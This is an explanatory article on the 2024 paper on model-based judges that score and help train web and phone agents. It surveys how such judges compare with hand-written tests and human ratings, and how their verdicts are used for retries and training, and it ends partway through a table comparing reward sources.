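# "Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents", the 2024 paper by Jiayi Pan, Alane Suhr and co-authors

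## Digital agents and the problem of scoring them

*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024) is a machine-learning paper about software agents that operate websites and phones for people, and about how to tell whether an agent has done what it was asked to do. Its six authors are Jiayi Pan, Yichi Zhang, Nicholas Tomlin, Yifei Zhou, Sergey Levine and Alane Suhr, of the University of California, Berkeley and the University of Michigan. They released it as a preprint in April 2024. It won a best paper award at a workshop of CVPR, a large computer vision conference, and appeared later that year at COLM, the Conference on Language Modeling. Pan and colleagues found that a general-purpose model can judge from the record of an agent's attempt whether it succeeded, and that these judgments, though fallible, can be used to improve the agent.

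### What a digital agent does

A digital agent is a model that carries out a written instruction by clicking, typing and scrolling on a website or device. The paper's example is an instruction for a shopping site: "Tell me the cost of my latest canceled order." The agent has to get from the starting page to the user's account page, and then to the list of past orders. There it has to find the most recent order marked as canceled and report its total.

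At each step, the agent receives the current page as a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a compact text outline of the page's buttons, links and text). It chooses one action, such as clicking a link, and the site responds with a new page. These steps repeat until the agent stops and gives its answer. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the screens the agent saw and the actions it took.

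Even this small task can go wrong in ways that are hard to spot. An agent might report the latest order even if the user canceled it, or find the right order but quote the price of a single item. In both cases it confidently states a dollar amount, just as it would if it were correct, so somebody has to check the answer against the site.

The check matters for training as well as for measurement. A reward is a number that measures how good an agent's behavior was, and training makes highly rewarded behavior more likely. Reward specification means stating what counts as success in a form that can train or steer an agent. A chess program gets its reward from the rules of the game, but a shop's website has no built-in rule for scoring an agent. Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023) noted in *Android in the Wild* that the software an agent operates on a phone generally gives no reward signal either.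 In early 2024 researchers judged success by writing a test for each task, comparing the agent's actions with a recorded human's, or having a person watch.

### Hand-written tests

The best-known set of tests came from *WebArena*, a benchmark by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023). It has 812 tasks, each with its own test. The researchers built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system, filled them with data from real sites, and ran everything on their own machines.

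If the task is a question, the test compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Some tests require an exact match, and others require only that the answer contain the right name or number. When an answer could be phrased in many ways, GPT-4 checks whether it means the same as the reference. So a model already did a little of the scoring in 2023, although it only had to compare a short answer with a correct one.

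If the task is to change something, a short program tests whether the agent succeeded. For example, when the instruction is to ask on the forum whether one needs a car in New York, the program fetches the newest post, checks that it is in the New York section, and searches its text for "a car in NYC". The program checks only the result, so the agent may take any route to it. Formally, Zhou and colleagues define a reward function over the agent's whole sequence of actions and the states the site passes through.

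These tests take a lot of work to write. Three of the benchmark's creators, all proficient in JavaScript, wrote the programs. Two people answered each question separately, and a third settled disagreements. Whoever wrote a test first had to complete the task themselves. Many of the programs also query a site's database or programming interface, which is easy on a self-hosted copy but usually impossible on a site someone else runs.

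The tests are also sometimes wrong. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed by hand the attempts that the tests had marked as failures on a 165-task subset of the benchmark. Across four configurations of an agent built on GPT 5.5, the tests had understated the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Because the agents succeeded on little more than a third of the tasks, this meant that between 15.5% and 24.6% of the verified successes in each configuration had been marked as failures. Common causes were strict formatting requirements and changes to the site that the final check missed. The review covered only attempts marked as failures, so it does not show how often the tests pass an attempt they should have failed.

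Scoring can also go wrong when tasks share a site. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebArena-Pro* that changes an agent makes during one WebArena task persist into the next. For example, an agent that cancels an order in one task could change the right answer to a later question about canceled orders.

### How often agents succeed

The best agent that Zhou and colleagues tested, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science graduate students, working on a sample of 170, completed 78.24% and took 110 seconds per task on average. The GPT-4 figure is the natural starting point for *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, which sets out to improve a GPT-4 agent of this kind. A system called SteP had already scored higher by April 2024, with 33.5% on the public leaderboard as *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) reproduces it.

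Agents have since come close to the students' score. On the original benchmark, *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) reached 71.2% in January, and a June survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), lists a system called WebTactix at 74.3%. The survey treats such scores as results for a model together with the software around it, and *Web$hell*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), supports this treatment. They ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, through several interfaces on WebArena-Verified, a revised edition of the benchmark. The model completed 67.9% of the tasks through their own interface and 26.4% through one designed mainly for searching and reading.

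Agents have more room to improve on newer benchmarks. WebArena-Pro, from November 2026, has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, and some tasks require the agent to listen to audio or watch video. The benchmark's makers discarded candidate tasks that a model-based agent solved on the first try. The best two agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 62.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 72.6% on the desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0, which awards partial credit, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

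### Matching a recorded human

In 2024, researchers usually scored phone agents against recorded human demonstrations, which required no test and no working phone. Android in the Wild is a collection of 715,142 such demonstrations covering 30,378 instructions. People followed the instructions on simulated Android phones while software recorded each screen and gesture. To score an agent, researchers show it an instruction and one of the recorded screens, ask for the next action, and compare its choice with what the human did.

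Rawles and colleagues call this action matching, and they define a match generously. Two taps match if the distance between them is within 14% of the screen's size, or if both fall inside the enlarged outline of the same detected button or label. Two scrolls match if both are vertical or both are horizontal. The partial score of an episode is the number of matching actions divided by the number of steps, and the complete score requires every action to match. An agent that matches five actions in a six-step recording gets a partial score of 83% and no credit for completion.

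Action matching takes few resources and gives repeatable results, but Rawles and colleagues acknowledge that it sacrifices accuracy for these advantages. Most tasks can be completed in more than one way, and an agent loses credit when it departs from the human's route, even for an equally good one. For instance, pressing the phone's back button often does the same thing as pressing the app's back arrow, but the two count as different actions because they are in different places on the screen. When people checked a sample of episodes, they usually found more successes than the complete score indicated.

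Recorded screens cause an error in the other direction. Whatever the agent chooses, the next screen it sees is the one the human reached. It never has to recover from its own mistakes, so it can get a high partial score while almost never finishing a task. "Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents" gives a clear example. Three phone agents attempted instructions from Android in the Wild, and people judged the whole attempts. Action matching ranked the larger version of an agent called Auto-UI above the smaller one, but the larger version's actual success rate was close to zero and the smaller one's was clearly better.

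The recordings were also less reliable than a standard should be. About 36% of the human demonstrations that Pan and colleagues checked did not carry out the instruction. Some people had stopped early, and others had done a different task or got a detail wrong. An agent that copied one of these failed demonstrations exactly would get full marks without completing the task.

### Having a person watch

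A person who watches the attempt can accept an unusual route or an oddly phrased answer, and needs no access to the site's database. Human judgment is the closest thing to a direct measurement, and researchers use it to check the other methods. But Rawles and colleagues observed that judging an agent live takes constant attention and is prone to error. They used it on only a small subset of episodes, an average of 86.5 from each group of test data they examined.

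If checking an attempt took 110 seconds, as long as the students needed to do a WebArena task, a person would need about 25 hours to check one attempt at each of the 812 tasks. That may be manageable for a final evaluation, but it is much less so for training, where the agent changes as it learns and every round produces new attempts to judge.

### A judge for any instruction

None of this helps when a user gives an instruction on an arbitrary website. Nobody has written a test for the canceled-order question on that shop or recorded a human answering it, and the researcher probably could not query the shop's database anyway. A person could watch the agent, but would have to watch every attempt.

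"Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents" proposes using a general-purpose model to score agents. The model reads the instruction and the trajectory and judges whether the attempt succeeded. The paper calls such a model an evaluator, though "judge" is now the more common word. The evaluator needs no new code when the site or the instruction changes, because it works from the same kind of record for every task. However, it doesn't have the reference answer that a WebArena test starts from.

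Pan, Suhr and their co-authors built some judges around a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, and others around a text-only model that is given written descriptions of the screens. The judges' verdicts agreed between 74.4% and 92.9% of the time with the oracle, the reference verdict used to score a judge, which comes from either a hand-written test or a human label. The researchers then used the judges' verdicts to decide when an agent should try again and which of its actions it should learn to imitate.

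Benchmark designers have since adopted part of the idea. In WebArena-Pro, people write a short list of criteria for each task. Code checks the criteria that have one unambiguous result, and a model judge makes the final decision on the others. Judging a full run of 300 tasks costs less than $4, compared with $166 for running the Codex agent. But people still have to write criteria for every task, which the 2024 proposal was meant to avoid.

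### Two kinds of mistake

A judge can be wrong by calling a failed attempt a success (a false positive) or a successful attempt a failure (a false negative). The table uses invented counts for 100 attempts, of which 20 really succeeded.

| Judge's verdict | Really succeeded | Really failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 16 | 8 (false positives) | 24 |
| Failure | 4 (false negatives) | 72 | 76 |
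| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

This judge is right about 88 of the 100 attempts, so its accuracy is 88%. Precision is the share of the attempts it labels as successes that really succeeded, here 16 out of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of real successes that it labels as successes, here 16 out of 20, or 80%.

Accuracy alone can be misleading when success is rare. A judge that always answered "failure" would be right about 80 of these attempts without recognizing a single success. For the GPT-4 agent that completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks, the same judge would agree with the tests more than 85% of the time. The problem is clear from its recall, which is zero, and its precision, which can't be computed because it never answers "success".

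In practice, the columns headed "really" contain the oracle's verdicts, which can be wrong. The audit by Gan and colleagues found that hand-written tests reject a fair number of good attempts. Suppose the canceled order cost $48.00 and the agent answers "48 dollars". A test that requires an exact match records a failure. If a judge correctly accepts the answer, the table counts that as a false positive.

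## How the paper's judges work and how often they are right

Pan and colleagues define a judge as a function that turns a trajectory into a list of rewards:

r = evaluate(x, a, s)

Here x is the instruction, a = ⟨a₀, …, aₙ⟩ is the list of the agent's actions, and s = ⟨s₀, …, sₙ₊₁⟩ is the list of screens it saw, stored as screenshots. The list of screens is one longer because it includes the starting screen. The output r = ⟨r₀, …, rₙ⟩ has one number per action.

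A judge can rate the attempt as a whole, which takes a single query to the model. The last action then gets 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and every earlier action gets 0. For example, an agent that finds the cost of the canceled order in six actions gets 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.

A judge can also rate each action separately, with one query per action. An action gets 1 if it completes the task, a value p of zero or more if it makes progress, and a negative value d if it does not help. The rating depends on the goal as well as the action. In the prompt's worked examples, going to the home screen from London's weather page leads away from the goal when the user wants the weather in New York, but going there from the Amazon app counts as progress when the user wants to order from the Starbucks app. The model is instructed to answer "not-sure" if it is unsure.

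The training experiments use these per-step ratings. People agreed with 43 of 50 randomly chosen ratings (86%). Because the sample is so small, the true figure could plausibly be from about 74% to 93%. The accuracy figures below are for verdicts on whole attempts.

### Judging from a screenshot

The simpler of the two designs, called end-to-end, uses one vision-language model. Pan and colleagues chose GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and did not train it for the task. The model receives the instruction, the list of actions, a screenshot of the last screen and any reply the agent gave the user. It writes its reasoning and then answers "success" or "failure".

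The prompt for WebArena contains some general rules about success. If the user asked for information, the agent's reply must contain it or state that it is not available. If the user wanted to reach a page or change something, the model should ignore the reply and examine the actions and the final page. The prompt also includes a warning about missing steps. For example, an agent asked for a shop's top-searched items should have sorted the items by number of searches. So people still had to define success, but once for each kind of task instead of once for each task. The prompt for phones has no such rules, only the question of whether the agent completed the task.

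Although the formal definition includes every screen, the judges of whole attempts receive only the last one. Adding earlier screens did not improve the verdicts in preliminary experiments, probably because the models of the time handled long inputs poorly. But the last screen can lack evidence that a judge needs. Suppose an agent is asked for the total of the most recent canceled order, and it opens a canceled order and reports the total. The last screen confirms the amount, but it may not show whether a more recent order was also canceled.

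### Describing the screen first

GPT-4V was expensive and available only through OpenAI's service. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were cheaper but described screens poorly. The alternative design therefore uses a captioner, which describes the screen in text, and a separate reasoner, which produces a verdict from that description.

Pan and colleagues built the captioner by fine-tuning Qwen-VL-chat, an open-weight vision-language model, on 1,263 screenshots (557 from websites, 596 from Android and 110 from iPhones) paired with detailed descriptions. GPT-4V drafted the descriptions, and the researchers corrected or removed those with obvious errors. The captioner also receives the text that a separate text-recognition program finds in the screenshot, which makes it less likely to invent words.

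The captioner does not see the user's instruction, because the researchers found that including it made hallucination worse. The captioner would describe things that mattered to the task but were not on the screen. If the instruction mentioned a canceled order, for instance, the captioner might describe a shipped order as canceled. The reasoner can't see the page, so it couldn't catch the mistake.

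The reasoner is a text-only model that receives the description, the list of actions and the instruction. The researchers tried GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open-weight model. With Mixtral, the whole judge can run on a researcher's own machines. A person can also read the description to see what the verdict was based on. But the reasoner can't use any detail that the description leaves out. Phone agents also record taps as screen coordinates, which mean little to a model that reads only text.

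### The 2024 results

The table gives each judge's accuracy against the oracle.

| Judge | WebArena | Android |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Qwen-VL-chat, judging directly | 68.0% | 70.2% |
| Captioner + Mixtral | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| Captioner + GPT-4 | 82.1% | 89.8% |

On WebArena, the judges assessed a GPT-4 agent's attempts, and their verdicts were checked against the benchmark's hand-written tests. On Android, their verdicts were checked against human judgment. The Android attempts covered 120 tasks and came from three agents (CogAgent and two sizes of Auto-UI) and the people who recorded the original demonstrations.

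The headline range of 74.4% to 92.9% excludes the baseline, in which Qwen-VL-chat judged directly. The captioner with Mixtral beat this baseline by 6.4 points on WebArena and 22.7 on Android, which Pan and colleagues take as support for separating captioning from judging. But that combination also had fine-tuning and a second model, so the comparison does not show how much the separation itself contributed.

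The researchers also checked whether the judges ranked the four sources of Android attempts in the same order as people did. They used Kendall's correlation, which is the number of pairs of sources in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The judges scored 100%, and action matching scored 66.7%.

Four sources make only six pairs, so a score of 66.7%, or (5 − 1) / 6, means that five pairs were in the right order and one was in the wrong order. The wrong pair was the two sizes of Auto-UI. The perfect score is encouraging, but the ranking was easy because the human demonstrations were clearly the best and the larger Auto-UI was clearly the worst. The result is only weak evidence that a judge can rank agents of similar ability.

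### When most attempts fail

All four judges were less accurate on WebArena than a judge that always answered "failure" would have been. The agent succeeded so rarely that such a judge would have agreed with the tests on 85.6% of the tasks. Pan and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from their figures.

The same figures also put an upper limit on precision. A real judge and the always-"failure" judge give different verdicts only on attempts that the real judge calls successes. If the always-"failure" judge is more accurate overall, most of those attempts must have been failures, so the real judge's precision must be below 50%. For the captioner with GPT-4, the most accurate judge on WebArena, precision against the tests could not have been higher than about 45%, even if the judge had recognized every success.

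Such a judge can still be useful. If the captioner with GPT-4 recognized half of the successes, its precision would be about 40%. An attempt it accepted would then be nearly three times as likely to pass the test as an average attempt.

The Android results compare better with a judge that always answers "failure". About 64% of the human demonstrations succeeded. If each source supplied a quarter of the attempts, these successes alone made up 16% of the total, so the always-"failure" judge could have been right at most 84% of the time. Three of the four real judges scored about 90% or more. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on phones, in which the best judge scored a similar 90.9%.

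### Checking the judges against experts

Some of the apparent false positives on WebArena may have been real successes that the tests rejected. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to check, with expert judgments of 1,302 attempts from five benchmarks, including WebArena, by agents built on four models. Six web-agent researchers recorded whether each attempt succeeded, whether it risked side effects and whether the agent got stuck repeating itself. A second expert also judged one agent's WebArena attempts and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

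Lù and colleagues rebuilt both 2024 designs with GPT-4o, a stronger model than the original GPT-4. They compared these judges with the benchmarks' own tests and with simpler judges of their own. The best of the simpler judges read the accessibility tree of the final page.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot judge, rebuilt with GPT-4o | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Captioning judge, rebuilt with GPT-4o | 67.7% | 71.9% |
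| Lù and colleagues' own GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Hand-written tests | 83.8% | 55.9% |

Nearly a third of the attempts the rebuilt judges accepted had failed, and none of the 12 model judges in the study reached 70% precision. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but a GPT-4o judge wrote that the agent had bought it. The two rebuilt designs performed almost identically, which suggests that captioning no longer helps once the vision-language model can read a screen well.

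The tests produced fewer false positives but missed 44% of the real successes. One WebArena task asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but failed because the test required the name alone. Experts put the GPT-4o agent's success rate on WebArena at 42.3%, compared with 25.6% on the tests. An agent built on Qwen2.5-VL ranked above the GPT-4o agent on the tests, but the experts ranked it below.

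So the 2024 judges were probably better than their agreement with the tests suggests. On the WebArena attempts, the rebuilt judges had precisions of 67.6% and 68.8% against the experts, well above the 45% limit calculated earlier. The experts' labels are more reliable than the tests, but that explains only part of the difference. The rebuilt judges also used a better model, and the newer agents succeeded more often, which raises precision because there are fewer failures to accept by mistake.

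Precision also varied with the type of task. Both rebuilt judges reached at least 96% on WorkArena, a set of basic office-software tasks, but only 56% and 61% on VisualWebArena, where tasks depend on images.

### Long attempts on live websites

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested the screenshot judge on real websites. Their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 sites. Six agents attempted the tasks, and at least two people labeled each attempt. The 2024 design agreed with these labels 79.4% of the time on average with GPT-4o and 79.5% with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Both scores are well above the average of about 61% that a judge would have gotten by always answering "failure".

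The GPT-4o judge did worst on OpenAI's Operator, the most persistent agent, which often produced more than 100 screenshots in a single attempt. The judge agreed with people on 71.7% of Operator's attempts, compared with 84.7% for a simpler agent called SeeAct. Agreement on Operator's attempts fell as the number of steps rose. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the judge seeing only the last screen. For example, an agent may set a price filter early on, and the final page may not show whether the filter was right.

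Their own judge, WebJudge, looks for evidence throughout the attempt:

1. A model reads the instruction and lists the requirements for success. For the canceled-order question, these might be that the order was canceled, that it is the latest such order, and that the agent found its total.
2. The model describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those above a set score.
3. The model gives a verdict based on the instruction, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

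WebJudge agreed with people 83.6% of the time with GPT-4o and 85.7% with o4-mini. Agreement stayed fairly high even for attempts of 80 steps. A version that used a small, specially trained model to select the screenshots reached 87.0%.

On the agent attempts in Lù and colleagues' study, WebJudge with o4-mini had a precision of 82.0%, almost as high as that of the hand-written tests. But like the tests, it was too strict, and it put the GPT-4o agent's success rate on WebArena at 32.1%, about ten points below the experts' figure. Its precision may be lower on other tasks, since *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that WebJudge accepted at least 22% of failed attempts.

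### Better models and better evidence

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WebRetriever*, retested the screenshot judge on a benchmark of 1,550 tasks across 800 websites. It agreed with people 66.9% of the time with GPT-4o, 70.3% with o4-mini and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. By human judgment, agents completed 21.1% of the basic navigation tasks, or 29.2% when they had written instructions for using the site. A judge that always answered "failure" would have been right about 79% and 71% of the time in those two conditions, so the GPT-4o judge again did worse. *VeriCUA* (2026) found similar accuracies, from 71.6% to 78.4%, for a plain vision-language judge in three phone and desktop environments.

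Dong and colleagues got better results by giving the judge more evidence. Their method, NavEval, adds the requests that the browser sent to the website, which contain the exact search terms and filter settings. It agreed with people 91.2% of the time. Most of the gain came from the added evidence rather than the model. With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement across three agents averaged 67.8% for the 2024 design and 86.4% for NavEval, a difference of nearly 19 points. Switching the 2024 design from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5 added only 9 points. NavEval's advantage may be smaller on tasks that depend less on searching and filtering.

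Newer models have also become more cautious judges. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested several on 292 of Lù and colleagues' attempts, of which 92 had succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 56 attempts, of which only 6 had failed (89.3% precision), but it missed 42 of the 92 successes (54.3% recall). GPT-5.6 with reasoning was more lenient, with 81.1% precision and 65.2% recall. These judges read text instead of screenshots, so their results are not directly comparable with those from 2025.

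The low recall depends partly on the threshold for counting an attempt as a success. Subramanian's judges gave each attempt a probability of success, and the figures count anything above 50% as a success. Given a random success and a random failure, Claude Opus 5.5 assigns the success the higher probability about 93% of the time. A lower threshold would therefore recover some of the missed successes, but it would also accept more failures.

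## Using the judgments to improve agents

How strict a judge should be depends on how researchers use its judgments. When Pan and colleagues had an agent retry tasks, rejecting successful attempts did more harm than accepting failed ones. The reverse is probably true when researchers use the judgments to train an agent.

### Trying again after a failure

For retrying, Pan and colleagues used Reflexion, a method that Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name. It leaves the agent's weights alone and changes only the text in its prompt. On WebArena it worked like this:

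1. The agent attempts the task.
2. The judge gives a verdict. If the verdict is "success", the agent stops and that attempt counts.
3. If the verdict is "failure", GPT-4 reads the instruction and the record of the attempt, then writes a short reflection on what went wrong and a new plan.
4. The agent starts the task again with the reflection in its prompt. It can do this for up to three rounds.

In one example in the agent's prompt, an agent looking for restaurants near Carnegie Mellon University searched for the university and then for "restaurants", which brought up restaurants in another city. The reflection suggests searching for "restaurants near CMU" instead. The researchers discarded the judge's written reasoning, so the reflecting model had to find the cause of a failure by itself.

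Without retries, the agent completed 15.6% of the tasks. With GPT-4V as the judge, it completed about 20.2%, a relative improvement of 29%, or about 37 more of the 812 tasks. With the captioner and Mixtral as the judge, the relative improvement was 16%. The benchmark's hand-written tests scored the final attempts in every case. The researchers also ran Reflexion with these tests as the judge, which gives an upper bound because the agent then stops exactly when its attempt passes the test that determines its score.

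Pan and colleagues did not test retrying without a reflection, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reflections rather than the extra attempts. An experiment by Shinn and colleagues suggests that the verdict matters a great deal. The base model solved 60% of a set of programming problems. An agent that reflected without testing its programs solved only 52%, and one that tested without reflecting solved 60%.

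### When a retry does harm

In a preliminary analysis, Pan and colleagues found that false negatives hurt the agent more than false positives. A false negative makes the agent redo a task it had already completed, which it nearly always fails to do, while a false positive only makes it miss a chance to retry.

The reflection probably contributes to this. The prompt tells the model that the attempt failed and asks it to think differently, but after a false negative there is no failure to explain. *Honest Lying* (2026) points out that Reflexion relies on a correct diagnosis, and that a false one can stay in memory and mislead the agent in later attempts.

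A simple model shows when retrying pays off. Let b be the agent's success rate on the first attempt, m the share of successes that the judge misses, and f the share of failures that it accepts. Let k be the chance that a retry succeeds after a real success, and q the chance that it succeeds after a real failure. After one round, the success rate is

b(1 − m) + bmk + (1 − b)(1 − f)q

The terms cover successes that the judge accepts, successes that the agent has to repeat, and failures that the agent corrects. If b = 0.156, m = 0.2, f = 0.1, k = 0.1 and q = 0.08, the success rate rises from 15.6% to about 18.9%. Only b is measured, and the other values are illustrative.

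With these numbers, a false negative replaces a success with a 10% chance of success, so it loses 0.9 of a task on average. A false positive gives up an 8% chance of success, so it loses 0.08. False positives are more common because most attempts fail, but false negatives still lose about four times as many tasks in total, which fits the preliminary finding.

Retrying can lower the success rate of an agent that succeeds more often. If b is 0.6 and the other values stay the same, one round lowers the success rate from 60% to about 52.1%, because the agent has more successes to lose and fewer failures to correct. In this example, retrying stops helping once the first-attempt success rate passes about 29%.

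But k and q would change, because a stronger agent would probably be better at repeating a success and at correcting a failure. With k = 0.8 and q = 0.3, one round would raise the success rate from 60% to 68.4%. The harm from false negatives therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can repeat its successes.

Programming is at the other extreme. A false negative may do a coding agent little harm, because the agent can submit the same program again, but a false positive makes it submit a wrong program too early. Shinn and colleagues had their agent write its own tests. Of the programs that passed these tests, 16.3% were wrong on the MBPP benchmark, but only 1.4% on HumanEval.

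Retrying also assumes that the first attempt can be undone. Researchers can reset their own copy of an online shop, but a user of a real shop cannot. If an agent correctly places an order and the judge marks the attempt as a failure, the retry may place a second order.

### Imitating the better actions

Reflexion helps an agent only with the task at hand. For lasting improvement, Pan and colleagues used filtered behavior cloning, which trains an agent to imitate only the actions it took that a judge rated well.

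The researchers began with iPhones, for which there was little training data. Their agent, CogAgent, had been trained mainly on websites and Android. They wrote 132 tasks for Apple's built-in apps and set aside 52 for testing. On the other 80, they collected 737 attempts, making the agent's choices more random than usual so that the attempts would vary.

The captioner with Mixtral then rated each action. The researchers kept only the actions rated as completing the task or making progress, and trained the agent to choose them when given the same screens. Some ratings were wrong, so some bad actions probably remained.

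A failed attempt can still supply good examples under this method. An agent that opens the right settings page but then changes the wrong setting can learn from the steps that led to the page. This is useful when successes are rare. If CogAgent had the same success rate on the training tasks as on the test, only about 113 of its 737 attempts succeeded completely.

The researchers also trained a version of the agent on all of its actions, good and bad, a method they call self-training. They repeated the experiment on Android with a smaller agent, Auto-UI-base, using 560 training tasks and 96 test tasks.

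| Agent | iPhone tasks completed (of 52) | Android tasks completed (of 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 15 |
| Trained on all its actions | 11 | 18.9 |
| Trained on the well-rated actions | 14 | 26.0 |

The headline improvements of 75% on iPhones and 73% on Android are the filtered agent's gains over the untrained agent. Some of that gain came from self-training, which needs no judge. Filtering added 3 of the 6 extra tasks completed on iPhones and about 7 of the 11 on Android, so the filtered agent completed 27% more tasks than the self-trained agent on iPhones and 38% more on Android.

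The iPhone result is weak evidence. With 52 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 8% to 28% for the original agent and from about 17% to 40% for the agent trained with filtering. The three-task difference between filtering and self-training could easily be due to chance. Two of the test instructions also appear word for word in the training list, and several others are close paraphrases, so the test is a poor measure of performance on unfamiliar tasks.

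The Android result is more convincing because the figures for the trained agents are averages over three training runs, and the variation between runs (about one task) was much smaller than the gain from filtering. That variation does not include the uncertainty from testing on only 96 tasks.

### Why false positives matter more in training

Researchers can also filter whole attempts, keeping every action from an attempt that the judge accepts. The quality of the training data then depends on the judge's precision:

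precision = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

Suppose the agent succeeds on 15% of its attempts, and the judge again misses 20% of successes and accepts 10% of failures. Precision is then 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.085), or about 59%, so about four in ten of the attempts the agent learns to imitate are failures. If the agent succeeded on 60% of its attempts, the same judge would have a precision of about 92%.

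False positives therefore matter most when the agent is weak. For the agent that succeeds 15% of the time, halving the false-positive rate would raise precision from 59% to 74%, while halving the miss rate would raise it only to 61%. Missed successes mainly reduce the amount of training data, which researchers can make up for by collecting more attempts. They are a bigger problem if the judge keeps missing the same kind of success, such as an unusual but valid route, because the agent then never learns from it.

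### From imitation to reinforcement learning

Filtered cloning gives every kept action the same weight, while reinforcement learning can account for how hard the task was and how much each action helped. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, June 2024) used reinforcement learning to train phone agents. Its seven authors included Pan, Suhr, Levine and Yifei Zhou.

Their judge was an extended version of the 2024 screenshot judge. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, and its prompt included example attempts that people had labeled. The reward r was again 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one.

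A single verdict does not show which actions were good, so the researchers trained two more models to predict the agent's chance of success. One predicts it from the instruction alone. Subtracting this prediction from r gives more weight to successes on hard tasks. For example, a success scores 0.8 if the predicted chance was 20%, but 0.1 if it was 90%. Training uses the highest-scoring attempts, so the agent trains less on tasks it can already do.

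The other model, V, predicts the chance of success from the current screen. For each action before the last, the researchers calculate

A = wr + (1 − wr)(V(next screen) − V(current screen))

The weight w gets larger toward the end of the attempt. If the attempt failed, r is 0, and A is the change in the predicted chance of success. If the attempt succeeded, the action also gets some credit for the outcome. The agent learns to imitate actions for which A is greater than 1/H, where H is the maximum number of steps. The researchers thus get ratings for single actions without asking the judge for them.

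On shopping tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 17.7% to 67.2%, while filtered cloning with the same judge reached 57.8%. On a set of general phone tasks, the trained agent reached 71.9%, compared with 61.5% for filtered cloning. An automatic judge also allowed training to continue as websites changed. An agent that stopped learning in early June gradually got worse over the following days, but one that continued training did not.

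The judge that supplied the rewards also produced these scores, so it is important to check them against human ratings. In the best shopping run, the agent's success rate was 68.8% by human rating and 71.9% by the judge's. For filtered cloning, the figures were 61.5% and 60.4%. The large improvement is therefore real, but the advantage over filtered cloning falls from 11.5 points to 7.3 when humans do the rating.

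Bai and colleagues report an average error of 2.8% for the judge. This appears to be the average difference between the success rates that people and the judge gave each agent, because those differences average about 2.9 points in their human check. The judge could have been wrong about a much larger share of individual attempts if its false positives and false negatives canceled out. The researchers also chose shopping tasks that were easy to judge, such as searching for a product and selecting the first result.

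### Training without a list of tasks

DigiRL still needed people to supply the instructions. In *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model generate them, usually from only a website's name. An agent attempts each generated task, and a judge accepts or rejects the attempt based on the last three screenshots and the agent's answer. The agent then learns to imitate everything in the accepted attempts.

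A small agent's success rate rose from 14.9% to 22.3% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites, and from 18.0% to 24.6% on a simplified version of WebArena. The WebArena result is especially useful because the score came from hand-written tests that were not used in training.

The judge did not have to be a good agent. The small model Qwen2VL-7B completed only 7.5% of the simplified WebArena tasks. Yet when it both invented the tasks and judged the attempts, the trained agent's success rate rose from 18.0% to 23.1%. Zhou, Yang and colleagues attribute this to success being easier to recognize than to achieve. For example, it is easier to see that a product is in the cart than to find it and put it there.

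In their human check, the judge wrongly accepted 4.2% of attempts and wrongly rejected 4.4%, so it was wrong about 8.6% of individual attempts. The two kinds of error largely cancelled out in its success rates, which differed from people's by only 1.7% on average. Its precision was about 83%.

Training on per-step ratings made the agent worse in this study. The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether each step brought the agent closer to the goal, then trained the agent on the approved steps. The ratings were too "generous", perhaps because a single step is harder to assess than a final result. The 2024 gains from per-step ratings came from a different judge and different tasks, so this result does not contradict them, but it shows that the method is fragile.

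### Comparing judges as sources of reward

The studies so far show that imperfect judges can improve agents, but not how much the judges' errors reduce that improvement. Wang and colleagues, who made MobileJudgeBench, addressed this in August 2026 by training the same phone agent with each of four sources of reward. One was the hand-written rules that come with AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. The other three were versions of a single judge built on different models. They kept all other training settings the same and used the AndroidWorld rules to score the trained agents.

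| Source of reward | Accuracy against people | Success on easy tasks (best version) | Success on all tasks (final version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 42.6% | 25.9% |
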